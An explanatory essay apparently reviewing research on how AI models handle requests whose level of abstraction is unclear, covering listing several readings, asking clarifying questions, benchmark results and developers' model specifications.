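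A language model that gives one answer tends to choose the same reading every time, rather than blending the readings as a segmentation model does when it draws one mask. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata asked a small open model, Qwen3 4B, ambiguous questions about databases and collected ten separate answers to each. No question's ten answers included every valid reading. Running a model several times is therefore no substitute for getting it to list the readings.

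The model learned to offer several readings through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns to favour those that score well. It first reasons about what the user could mean, then lists up to five readings, each with its own answer. Training needs only a set of valid answers to each question, so nobody has to write out the readings. This makes data easier to find, because valid answers accumulate whenever several people answer the same question differently.

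The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous. In both cases, the procedure first pairs the model's answers with the valid ones as well as it can, using each answer at most once. It then gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1 and adds these up. For an ambiguous question, the score is recall:

recall = total similarity / number of valid answers

For a clear question, which has only one valid answer, it is precision:

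precision = total similarity / number of answers listed

Suppose a request has two valid readings, the wheel and the car. A model that lists both gets a recall of 1, while one that lists only the car gets 1/2. If the request is clearly for the car, listing only the car gives a precision of 1, but listing the car, the wheel and a bus gives 1/3. Recall rewards the model for finding all the valid readings, and precision discourages it from inventing readings when there is only one.

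However, the two scores don't penalize wrong additions to the answer when a request is ambiguous. If the model answers the ambiguous request with the wheel, the car and a bus, its recall is still 1. Saparina and Lapata also repeated ambiguous questions until there were three for every clear one, so the scoring didn't penalize wrong additions in three quarters of the training examples.

They trained and tested separate versions of the model on two collections. Abg-CoQA has questions about a passage of text, asked in the middle of a conversation. Ambrosia has questions that the model must turn into database queries. They also tested the version trained on Ambrosia on a third collection, AmbiQT, which uses more complex databases and was not part of its training. The table gives results for ambiguous questions. Coverage is the share of valid readings that a response includes, and "before" refers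 to the same model given only written instructions to list readings.

| Collection | Training | Coverage | Questions with every valid reading listed | Listed answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Before | 62.3% | 45.5% | 42.7% |
| Abg-CoQA | After | 78.1% | 61.0% | 53.5% |
| Ambrosia | Before | 22.5% | 3.8% | 30.8% |
| Ambrosia | After | 82.4% | 74.1% | 77.5% |
| AmbiQT | Before | 20.5% | 9.3% | 27.2% |
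| AmbiQT | After | 66.9% | 49.1% | 58.2% |

The improvement on Ambrosia is huge, and the trained model also did far better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 (March 2026), which listed every valid reading for at most 16% of the questions. But the trained model had practised on questions of the same kind, so AmbiQT is a fairer test. There, an untrained Qwen model with 235 billion parameters listed every valid reading for 38.2% of the questions, against 49.1% for the trained model, which has 4 billion. A somewhat larger share of its listed answers was valid, too. Training clearly helps, but a larger model closes much of the gap, and today's best models may close more.

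Another test supports the choice of reinforcement learning. When Saparina and Lapata trained the same model to imitate reference answers instead, it listed every valid reading for 58.8% of the ambiguous questions in Ambrosia but only 9.1% of those in AmbiQT. It seems that imitation taught the model patterns specific to one dataset, while reinforcement learning taught it a more general way to look for alternative readings.

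Three annotators also judged whether the reading explained the answer in each of 172 reading-answer pairs, taken from 60 ambiguous questions. They said yes in 90.0% of the judgements on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on Ambrosia. They judged only this match, even where the answer itself was wrong. A matching reading is still useful beside a wrong answer, because a user can quickly dismiss the answer if the reading shows that it belongs to another question.

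Only some of this evidence concerns levels of abstraction. Most of the ambiguity in Abg-CoQA is about whom or what a word such as "he" refers to. One of its four types of ambiguity involves the level of an answer, as when a question about what some pupils were reading could be answered with "novels" or the title of one book. The reported scores don't separate this type from the others, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at noticing when a question leaves the level unclear.

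### Padding and what the user has to read

Each extra reading takes time to consider, so a model that lists too many slows down clear requests. The trained model listed too many. On clear questions from Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were right, although each question had one valid answer. On Ambrosia the figure was 74.7%.

Saparina and Lapata reply that in safety-critical uses, too many plausible readings are better than one wrong reading that the user never learns about. This is persuasive for a request that could delete files, but much less so for ordinary requests. The balance between listing too many readings and missing valid ones is also adjustable. When they trained the model without repeating the ambiguous questions, more than 80% of the answers it listed for such questions were valid, but it listed every valid reading for only 15.5% of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA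 and 9.2% in Ambrosia. A designer could presumably choose an amount of repetition in between.

Some padding is repetition. In one request for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget could have applied to both genres or only to thrillers. The model listed five readings, four of which meant the same thing. A system can easily remove such repeats by running each query and merging the readings that return the same results. The same check works for levels of abstraction. On a site that lists only cars, "car" and "vehicle" return identical results, so there is no reason to show both.

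A fixed limit on the number of readings can leave some out. In AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, about 7% of the questions have more than five readings and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may work better in such cases. They also suggest listing the likely readings as options and letting users type their own answer if none fits. Their results show that a model can list readings, but they did not test which format users prefer.

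### Showing wheels and cars

The tapped wheel is a nearly ideal case for this approach, since searches take little compute and people can take in pictures at a glance. The system could cover all four readings with two labelled rows, "Wheels like this one" and "Cars like this one", each with the most similar items first. The row of cars would serve users who want the same model, which appears first, as well as those who want any car or would accept any vehicle.

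Ranking still matters, since people are likely to look at the first row first. If the user has mentioned a cracked rim, the wheels belong on top. But if the order is wrong, the user only has to glance at the second row, rather than make a new request as they would after a mistaken single-reading reply.

The approach works less well when the output is a sound or an action. A smart speaker can't play the song and the album at the same time, and listening to a list of options takes much longer than looking at a row of pictures. If a user asks an assistant to repeat last Friday's dinner arrangements, it can't carry out both readings and let the user keep the better one, because both sets of invitations would already have been sent.

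A coding agent asked to "fix this test" could change either the test's expected value or the program. It can't apply both fixes to the same files, but it could make two copies of the project, apply one fix in each, and show the user both. This may be worthwhile for a small fix, because the user can compare two finished changes. For a long task, the agent would do twice the work and discard half of it, and the user would have twice as much code to review. The agent would do better to describe each fix in a sentence and wait for the user to choose, which amounts to asking a clarifying question.

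## Asking which level is meant

The best argument for asking a clarifying question is that the user usually knows the answer. One short reply can settle whether a user who tapped a wheel meant the wheel or the car. Asking also works for actions that a system can't try side by side. An assistant told to "do that again this week" can find out how much of last Friday's plan to repeat before it contacts anyone.

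### How librarians and other experts ask

People whose job is to answer requests routinely ask which level is meant, even though they can see the person asking and often know what similar people have wanted. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes how they do it, using recorded interviews with librarians and information specialists who mostly served technical staff.

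Taylor describes four stages in a person's need for information. It starts as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words. It then becomes a rambling description in the person's head, and after that a properly stated question. Finally, the person recasts the question to suit what the library seems able to supply. Taylor calls this last version the "compromised need", and it is usually what the librarian hears first. It can sound definite and even name a particular kind of document. A skilled librarian works back from it to the properly stated question, and sometimes to the rambling description.

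The opening request can be too broad or too narrow. One librarian recalled somebody interested in "contact terminals", a term that covers several kinds of electrical connector. The librarian suggested the spring terminals in plugs and jacks, then soldered terminals, and learned that the person meant the wrapped type. Another described an engineer who brings three references on a subject and asks if there are any more. That request can grow into a major project, because the engineer has no idea how much material exists.

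In *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025) found the same variety in other jobs. They interviewed 26 people who regularly answer difficult questions from the public, including 11 healthcare professionals, four lawyers, four librarians and a travel agent. Three strategies came up repeatedly.

When a question is too broad, experts "zoom in" by asking for details. A hotel concierge often hears "What's the best restaurant on the Las Vegas strip?" and first asks what type of food the guest likes. Asking about the budget would help less, because every price range includes many restaurants. When a question is too narrow, experts "zoom out" by supplying information that widens it. A patient with a high white blood cell count asked about lymphoma, and the doctor went through the more likely causes. When a question doesn't state the real need, experts "reframe" it. A patient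 asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse asked why the patient wanted to know and learned that the main worry was qualifying for weight-loss medication.

All three apply to the tapped wheel. A system zooms in when it asks which model of car the user has in mind, and zooms out when it mentions that other wheels would fit the same car. It reframes when it asks what the wheel is for and learns that the user has a cracked rim, which a garage might be able to repair.

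Both studies rely on experts' own accounts, and neither measured whether asking helped the people those experts served. But the experts agree that the first wording of a request is a poor guide to what a person wants. One librarian told Freeman and her co-authors, "People's opening question is very rarely exactly what they're asking about."

### A question the user can answer

A question about level works when it names the likely readings in words the user would use, so that one reply settles the choice. Most of the obvious questions about the tapped wheel don't do this.

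| Question | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Could you clarify what you mean?" | The user thought the tap was clear and doesn't know what to add. |
| "Which level of the part-whole hierarchy do you mean?" | Few users know the term. |
| "What colour would you like?" | The reply may help later, but wheels and cars both come in black. |
| "Do you want a wheel?" | "Yes" settles it, but "no" leaves open which cars or other vehicles would do. |
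| "Do you want another wheel like this, another car of this model, or any similar car?" | One reply settles both whether the user means the part or the whole and how broad the class of cars is. |

The last question leaves out "any vehicle" because few people who tap a car would accept a bus, and those who would can say so. The librarian in Taylor's example needed several exchanges because the librarian offered one kind of terminal at a time. A single question listing the spring, soldered and wrapped types would have settled it in one exchange.

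The problem with the question about colour is less obvious, because the reply does tell the system something about the user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but could not change the choice, whereas asking when the user has to arrive could change it.

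A designer can also check the options that a clarifying question offers. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions in *What Is a Clarification?* for rewriting an ambiguous question so that it expresses one reading. The rewritten question must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a valid answer to the original. Two rewritten questions with the same answer count as the same reading. In a question about level, the first condition rules out the option "the same kind of car", which could mean the model or the body style. The second rules out "another parking space", which is clear but isn't something the user asked for. The third removes duplicate options, much as a system can merge listed readings that return the same results.

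### Teaching models when and what to ask

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, divide the problem into deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the reply. To measure how much a good question could help, they gave the language model GPT-3 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, each with a clarifying question and the user's reply. This raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% when every valid reading counted equally. When they instead sampled readings from people's original answers to the ambiguous questions, as a stand-in for what users usually mean, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The gain was smaller because the model's first guess was already right for many of the common readings.

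Zhang and Choi conclude that a system shouldn't ask about every request that has two possible readings. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it hardly ever does. Their method for spotting the requests worth asking about has the model write a clarifying question and then generate ten replies that a user might give. It groups the replies that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly they are split:

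u = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of replies in each group. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk", the model generated a question about what type of trunk the user meant. Six replies specified the back of a car and four specified a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, eight replies specified awards won and two specified nominations, which gives 0.72. If all ten replies agree, the entropy is zero and the system should answer without asking.

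The idea is sensible, but it worked only moderately well. When the method could choose one request in ten to ask about, it achieved between 6% and 24% of the improvement from asking about all of them, depending on the model and the task. Choosing at random would achieve 10%. GPT-3 and Llama 2 are old models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary training discourages models from asking. Human raters usually compare two replies without seeing what happens next, and a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question. The researchers instead judge a question by the answers it leads to. For each valid reading of the request, a simulated user replies to the question and the model then answers. The question's score is the share of simulated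 users who get what they wanted.

Suppose one simulated user wants the wheel and another wants the car. If the system finds a car without asking, it satisfies one of them and scores 1/2. If it asks "The wheel or the car?", it can satisfy both and scores 1. If it asks "What colour?", it still has to guess which one each user wants, so it scores 1/2. Ties go to the direct answer, so training doesn't reward a question that doesn't help.

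They tested this on 1,960 general-knowledge questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. A version of Llama 3 that always answered directly had an F1 score of 24.8, and one that had learned from examples to ask scored 31.5. The second version scored 30.9 after further training with ordinary ratings of single replies, and 36.5 after training with the new scores instead. Part of the benefit may be artificial, because asking also helped a great deal with questions that had only one reading. The simulated user knew the right answer, and the researchers removed only replies that stated it outright, so the remaining replies could have contained hints.

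These models asked about everything, and teaching them to be selective was much harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, and one that always asked scored 32.8. The version that could choose agreed with human judgements about whether a question was ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, barely more than the 52.1% expected if it had asked equally often but at random.

CLEAT, the system that Huang and colleagues built, does better at this decision by measuring what each question adds. During training, it takes one point in a conversation and runs the rest of the task several times with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

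value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

If the agent finds the right thing in both runs when it asks but in only one of two runs when it doesn't, the value of asking is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero. Huang and colleagues keep measuring the value as the agent learns, because it can fall. For example, once an agent can work out from a message about a cracked rim that the user wants a wheel, it gains nothing by asking.

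After training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague instructions with fully specified ones. Across both kinds, it correctly chose whether to ask or proceed 83.95% of the time, up from 65.74% before training. It recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance, up from 54%.

Huang and colleagues also tried guiding the training by how much a reply would reveal about the user, rather than how much it would improve the result. Average scores were lower in all six settings they compared, which supports the point of the flight example. However, CLEAT learns only which detail to ask about. Its questions follow a fixed template, "Could you tell me:" followed by the missing item, so it never learns to offer the user a choice of readings.

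### Coding agents that have to ask

Two recent benchmarks test whether coding agents can ask good clarifying questions when told to, since models seldom ask them unprompted. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three unclear versions of each of 750 clear programming problems: one without the goal, one without a technical requirement, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. The vague-term version is the closest to a request that leaves its level of abstraction open, and it was the hardest. In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of problems after clarification but only 9% of the unclear versions, and just under 7% of those with a vague term. Three engineers had checked that the unclear versions were unsolvable without assumptions, so the gap would be smaller for everyday requests.

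The eleven agents differed in how efficiently they asked. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put everything it needed to ask into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data and only later ask about the sorting order. A system makes the same mistake if it asks "the wheel or the car?" in one message and "this model or any model?" in the next.

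*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 larger jobs, based on real commissions worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance site Upwork. The agent received an incomplete brief and could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but then had to build the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test for 6% of the jobs without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap in success rate caused by the missing information.

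An agent may still misunderstand after it gets a reply. When the researchers questioned the agents about requirements the client had fully explained, 3% to 6% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. An agent can guard against this before a long job by repeating the chosen reading in its own words, such as "I'll correct the expected value in the test and leave the program alone."

### Ambiguous for one model, clear for another

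These tests treat ambiguity as a property of the request, but Tang and colleagues argue that it also depends on the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question is ambiguous for a model that has information about both films, but not for one that has information about only the 2016 film.

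They call the number of valid answers to a question its world ambiguity, and the number of those answers that a particular model can give its model ambiguity. The second number determines what the model should do:

- with no valid answer, decline to answer
- with one, give it
- with two or more, ask

To count a model's valid answers, Tang and colleagues have it list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and then answer those questions afresh. Some of the listed answers are wrong, so an answer counts only if the model reliably returns to it. For example, if the model lists "Scarlett Johansson", it might write "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?", which it should then answer with "Scarlett Johansson". Deciding from this count worked better overall than giving the model the rule to apply itself. Larger models could generally give more of the valid answers.

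Zhang, Knox and Choi had suspected the same thing, and their results offer some support. Llama 2 scored 28.3 after learning from questions built around its own candidate answers, compared with 25.9 for questions built around answers people had listed. The difference was smaller for two other models, which also had to learn from Llama 2's candidates.

Better recognition can give a system more reason to ask which level is meant, because it can add possible readings. For example, a system can offer "another car of this model" as a reading only if it can recognise the model as well as the car.

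The rule for a single answer is harder to accept. A model that knows only the 2016 film will tell everybody "Scarlett Johansson" without warning, including people who meant the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. This matters when a request's level is unclear, because a parts shop's assistant may understand that the user could mean the car, even though it can find only wheels. It should at least state its assumption, for example, "Here are some wheels like that one. I can't search for cars."

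### How people react to being asked

The most common objection is that questions interrupt people. Taylor mentions research in which people cared more about how easy an information source was to use than about the amount or quality of its information. If that holds for AI systems, a tool that keeps asking could lose users even if its results improve.

The evidence on how users react to clarifying questions is limited but mostly favourable. Freeman and colleagues cite earlier work on conversational search in which clarification improved both the results and users' satisfaction. Those systems mostly handled simple choices that took one or a few turns, and "the wheel or the car?" is that kind of choice. But people who are satisfied with useful questions may not put up with needless ones. The training studies and the coding benchmarks can't show whether they would, because their simulated users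 never lose patience or leave.

Reactions probably also depend on what the system asks. The travel agent in the interviews said that people "really don't want to give you a budget", so the agent offers a cheaper destination such as Mexico beside a luxury one in the Caribbean and watches how they respond. A system should have a better reason to ask what a wheel is for than to ask whether the user wants a wheel or a car, because only the first answer might reveal something private.

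The timing of a question also matters. If the system asks halfway through a long job, the user may be away, and the work then stops until they return. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first message came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so it seems realistic to ask most questions before starting work.

Another objection is that the user has often already answered the question. A user who has just described a cracked rim will reasonably be annoyed by "the wheel or the car?", because the question suggests that the system ignored the description. This is a good argument against asking by reflex, which Zhang and Choi's method and CLEAT are both attempts to avoid. But a system has to read the context well to know that a question is unnecessary, so asking can't fully replace inference. How sure the system should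 be before it skips the question depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Users who haven't decided, such as the admirer of the parked car, can't yet answer "the wheel or the car?" Experts ask such people a different question. Taylor's librarians sometimes run a brief search and come back with "Is this what you mean?", which gives the person something to react to. A beauty shop employee whom Freeman and her co-authors interviewed often hears "How do I get good skin?" and asks what the customer doesn't like about their skin. A system could similarly ask the admirer, "What do you like about it?" The admirer may be able to say they like how low it sits, and the system can then look for cars.

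## What current systems do when the level is open

A system can ask which level the user means, or offer several readings, only if it detects that the request is ambiguous. Language models can often identify ambiguous questions when told to look for them, though they also flag many clear ones. When told to answer a question, they rarely ask what the user meant. Models from 2026 still tend to commit to one reading immediately, and telling them to ask can make them ask too many questions.

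### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous, in three settings. In the first, the models answered the questions. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, a separate model marked every answer that contained a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
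|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Every model except GPT-4 recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect more ambiguity than their responses show. Like Zhang, Knox and Choi, they suspect the cause is training that rewards whatever human raters find helpful.

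However, the models were worse at judging ambiguity than their success with ambiguous questions suggests. Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear questions almost as often as ambiguous ones. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, which told the two apart best, flagged ambiguous questions only about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of the rewritten questions, each of which spelled out a single reading. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they listed several ways a question can be ambiguous and asked for the possible interpretations, which encourages a model to find some. A system that asked for clarification whenever GPT-4o judged a request ambiguous would interrupt most users whose requests were clear.

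The low asking rates show that models rarely ask, but not that they always leave their choice of reading unstated. A reply that named its reading, or answered each reading separately, counted as an ordinary answer unless it also contained a question. The first setting also called for an answer, which may have discouraged questions.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages also made six of the ten models worse at recognising ambiguous questions, though the other four improved. Su and Cardie think the passages signal that the question is answerable. This is worrying for search assistants, which usually look at some results before they reply. If a search for cars like the tapped one returns good matches, the system may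 be even less likely to consider the wheel.

In the study, people often attributed a question's ambiguity to missing "scope", Su and Cardie's term for an open level. The models did so far less often, and too often cited "identity", where different people or things share a name. For the tapped wheel, a comparable error would be to consider which of two parked cars the user meant, but not whether the user meant the wheel. The finding suggests that a model can detect one ambiguity in a request and overlook the level. It doesn't show what share of open levels models miss altogether, because the comparison included only questions that a model had correctly called ambiguous.

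### Newer models

The models in that study were already old. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, three months before the paper's date. The two Claude models may be newer than the others, since they are listed as version 3.5 in the main text but 4.5 in an appendix.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two weaker open models on AmbigQA and two collections of requests for database queries and charts. In each conversation, a simulated user had one particular reading in mind. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions, and replied to any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment".

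Without instructions about ambiguity, the models generally answered at once. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.88, although the average question had only 1.26 details to settle. About 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 31% of Claude's contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

Those percentages are almost exactly what committing to one reading would produce. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. A model that always chose the same valid reading of a question would satisfy one simulated user per question:

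1,142 / 3,649 ≈ 31%

The same arithmetic shows that the test is harsher than ordinary use. The test weights obscure and obvious readings equally, but most real users presumably mean the obvious one.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. In one version, they told it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. For another, an AI tool reviewed 600 conversations and repeatedly revised the instructions to prevent the mistakes it found. The table gives averages per conversation on AmbigQA. The count of irrelevant questions gives more weight to those asked later.

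| Instructions | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask if ambiguous | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Revised after review | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversation, and most of the added length served little purpose. The share of faultless conversations fell from 36% to 17% for database queries but rose from 20% to 30% for charts, so the effect of asking depends on the task. The revised instructions did best on all three collections, but they were based on conversations from those same collections and may work less well elsewhere.

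Dutta and colleagues also tried Zhang and Choi's method of asking only when the likely replies disagree. It hardly changed GPT-5.4's behavior, and on AmbigQA the model made slightly more wrong assumptions with the method than without it.

More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this either. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of unclear programming requests, found that models that reason at length can write better code when the requirements are complete, but ask only slightly better questions when the requirements are incomplete. One suggested explanation is that these models try to work out the answer internally when a short question would settle it.

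Later models may behave differently, since GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the ambiguity in its reply to "What are all the titles?" but went ahead with a merged query without waiting for an answer. A deployed product also adds its own instructions, and GPT-5.4's results show how much those can change a model's behaviour.

### Broad words in research requests

Deep research agents search the web repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a request to such an agent is broader than what the user needs.

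For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu. When a report didn't meet their expectations, they reworded the request and tried again until it did. This gave 176 pairs of first and final requests in which the final one contained information the first lacked. In 45% of them, the first request lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population. In 37% it lacked a precise term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to use. Some requests lacked more than one of these.

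"Scope" means something different here than it does in Su and Cardie. In a "find all" query, leaving out the period or population drops a condition but keeps the type of thing the same, while replacing a precise term with a general one moves the type up the class hierarchy. The 37% is therefore the closer measure of how often the level was the problem. It doesn't measure how often people in general write too broadly, because it covers only requests that had already failed, from only three people. Some of the researchers may also have learned the precise term from the first report, so they could not have supplied it if the agent had asked, although they might have recognised it in a list of options.

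For a larger test, Wen and colleagues had a language model remove the same kinds of information from detailed requests in three existing benchmarks. They gave both versions to two specialised agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, and to GPT-5.4 with search tools. A judge model scored every report against the needs expressed in the detailed request. The table shows average scores, out of 1, on the benchmark with the largest losses.

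| Agent | Detailed request | Scope removed | Precise terms replaced | All three kinds of information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Across the three benchmarks, replacing precise terms significantly lowered the score in seven of nine comparisons. Removing preferences had less effect. For the two agents whose reports had checkable citations, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A reader who checks the sources would find nothing unusual, even though the report answers a broader question than the one they had in mind.

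One request asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When "a fungus" replaced the species name, DR Tulu's report covered other worm-trapping fungi and also structures in the fruiting bodies of a different group, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. General words don't always lower the score, though. Another request was about using sodium hydroxide to improve zeolite for purifying biogas. When "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced the two names, the report still discussed both materials, presumably because the rest of the request narrowed the possibilities, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

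The scoring is harsh, because a person who writes "a fungus" may well want to know about fungi in general. For that person, a report on two groups of fungi could be better than one on a single species. No agent can reliably recover a species name that the request doesn't contain, so part of the loss is due to missing information. But an agent can notice that the information is missing and respond to that.

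When general words had replaced precise ones, between 47% and 97% of the agents' reports gave no indication that anything was missing, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, in up to 18.1% of runs when the request had lost all three kinds of information and up to 9.5% when only the precise terms had been replaced. DR Tulu asked in at most 1% of runs and Tongyi-DR in at most 4.4%. DR Tulu doesn't support follow-up messages, so asking would have been of little use, but it could still have stated its assumptions in its reports.

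The agents seem to have filled the gap with a starting bias about what such requests usually mean. When the request lacked scope limits or all three kinds of information, fewer of their search terms came from the request, and more came from neither the request nor anything they had read. Wen and colleagues attribute these terms to what the models learned in training. When all three kinds of information were missing, the agents also switched more often between aspects of the topic and retrieved more new documents, but their later searches made no greater use of what they had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that such changes could be a sign that a request lacks something. This would help a system that can't judge ambiguity well from the words alone, though it would have to start searching before it could ask the user.

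### Whether stating the assumption helps

When the agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Stating an assumption does let the user see which reading the agent chose without having to wait.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the two groups of requests may have differed from the start. The gaps an agent notices are more likely to be serious, and those it overlooks may be so small that its first guess is adequate. This could explain the whole difference even if stating an assumption had no effect on the report.

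Suppose 80 requests have small gaps that cost 0.1 points each, and 20 have serious gaps that cost 0.4. The agent states an assumption for 15 of the serious ones and five of the small ones. The average losses are:

- with a stated assumption: (15 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.33
- without one: (5 × 0.4 + 75 × 0.1) / 80 = 0.12

Reports that state an assumption look almost three times worse than reports that don't, although stating it changed nothing. The comparison also combines three agents and three benchmarks, and the agents stated assumptions much more often on one benchmark than on the others. It is therefore poor evidence that stating an assumption makes a report worse. A fairer test would give an agent the same requests with and without an instruction to state its assumptions.

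The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an interpretation, which comes after the user reads the report. DR Tulu's report on "a fungus" included an explanation that it was interpreting trapping nets in two different systems. A user who wanted to know about *Duddingtonia flagrans* could see the mistake and name the species in the next request. Without the explanation, they might have to read most of the report to discover the problem, yet the score would still be 0.25. Still, the result is a useful warning to designers, because an agent that recognises a serious gap and then guesses will often guess wrong, even if it states its guess.

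### What developers ask of their models

Developers ask for more in their written guidance than these tests found. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend.

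The new version warns against two opposite mistakes, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. By Mowshowitz's account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover every reading if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. These are two of the four responses, offering several readings and asking, and their order works well for the tapped wheel. The system can show both wheels and cars, so it would do that before asking anything.

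The Spec also has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. Mowshowitz adds that models should not overgeneralise from this evidence or let it override the details of a request. An earlier message about a cracked rim should therefore count as evidence that the user means the wheel, but a user who once bought wheels and now writes "find me another car like this" should get cars.

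Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role in training the Claude models. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. The second example is a part-whole mistake, since the user asked to improve one aspect of the essay, not the whole essay.

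The constitution also distinguishes what a user wants right now from the goal behind it. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them. An agent asked to "fix this test" could follow this advice by making the narrow repair and mentioning any wider problem it noticed. This works well when the narrow repair is useful in itself, but not when the agent edits the test and the fault is in the program.

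In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents that act in the world. According to its release notes, an agent should stay within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, and should prefer reversible actions and minimize disruption. The first principle forbids obvious overreach but can't settle the level when it is open. An assistant told to "do that again this week" has permission to repeat something, but doesn't know whether that includes inviting the three friends. The second principle helps more, because the assistant can cancel a table reservation more easily than it can take back an invitation.

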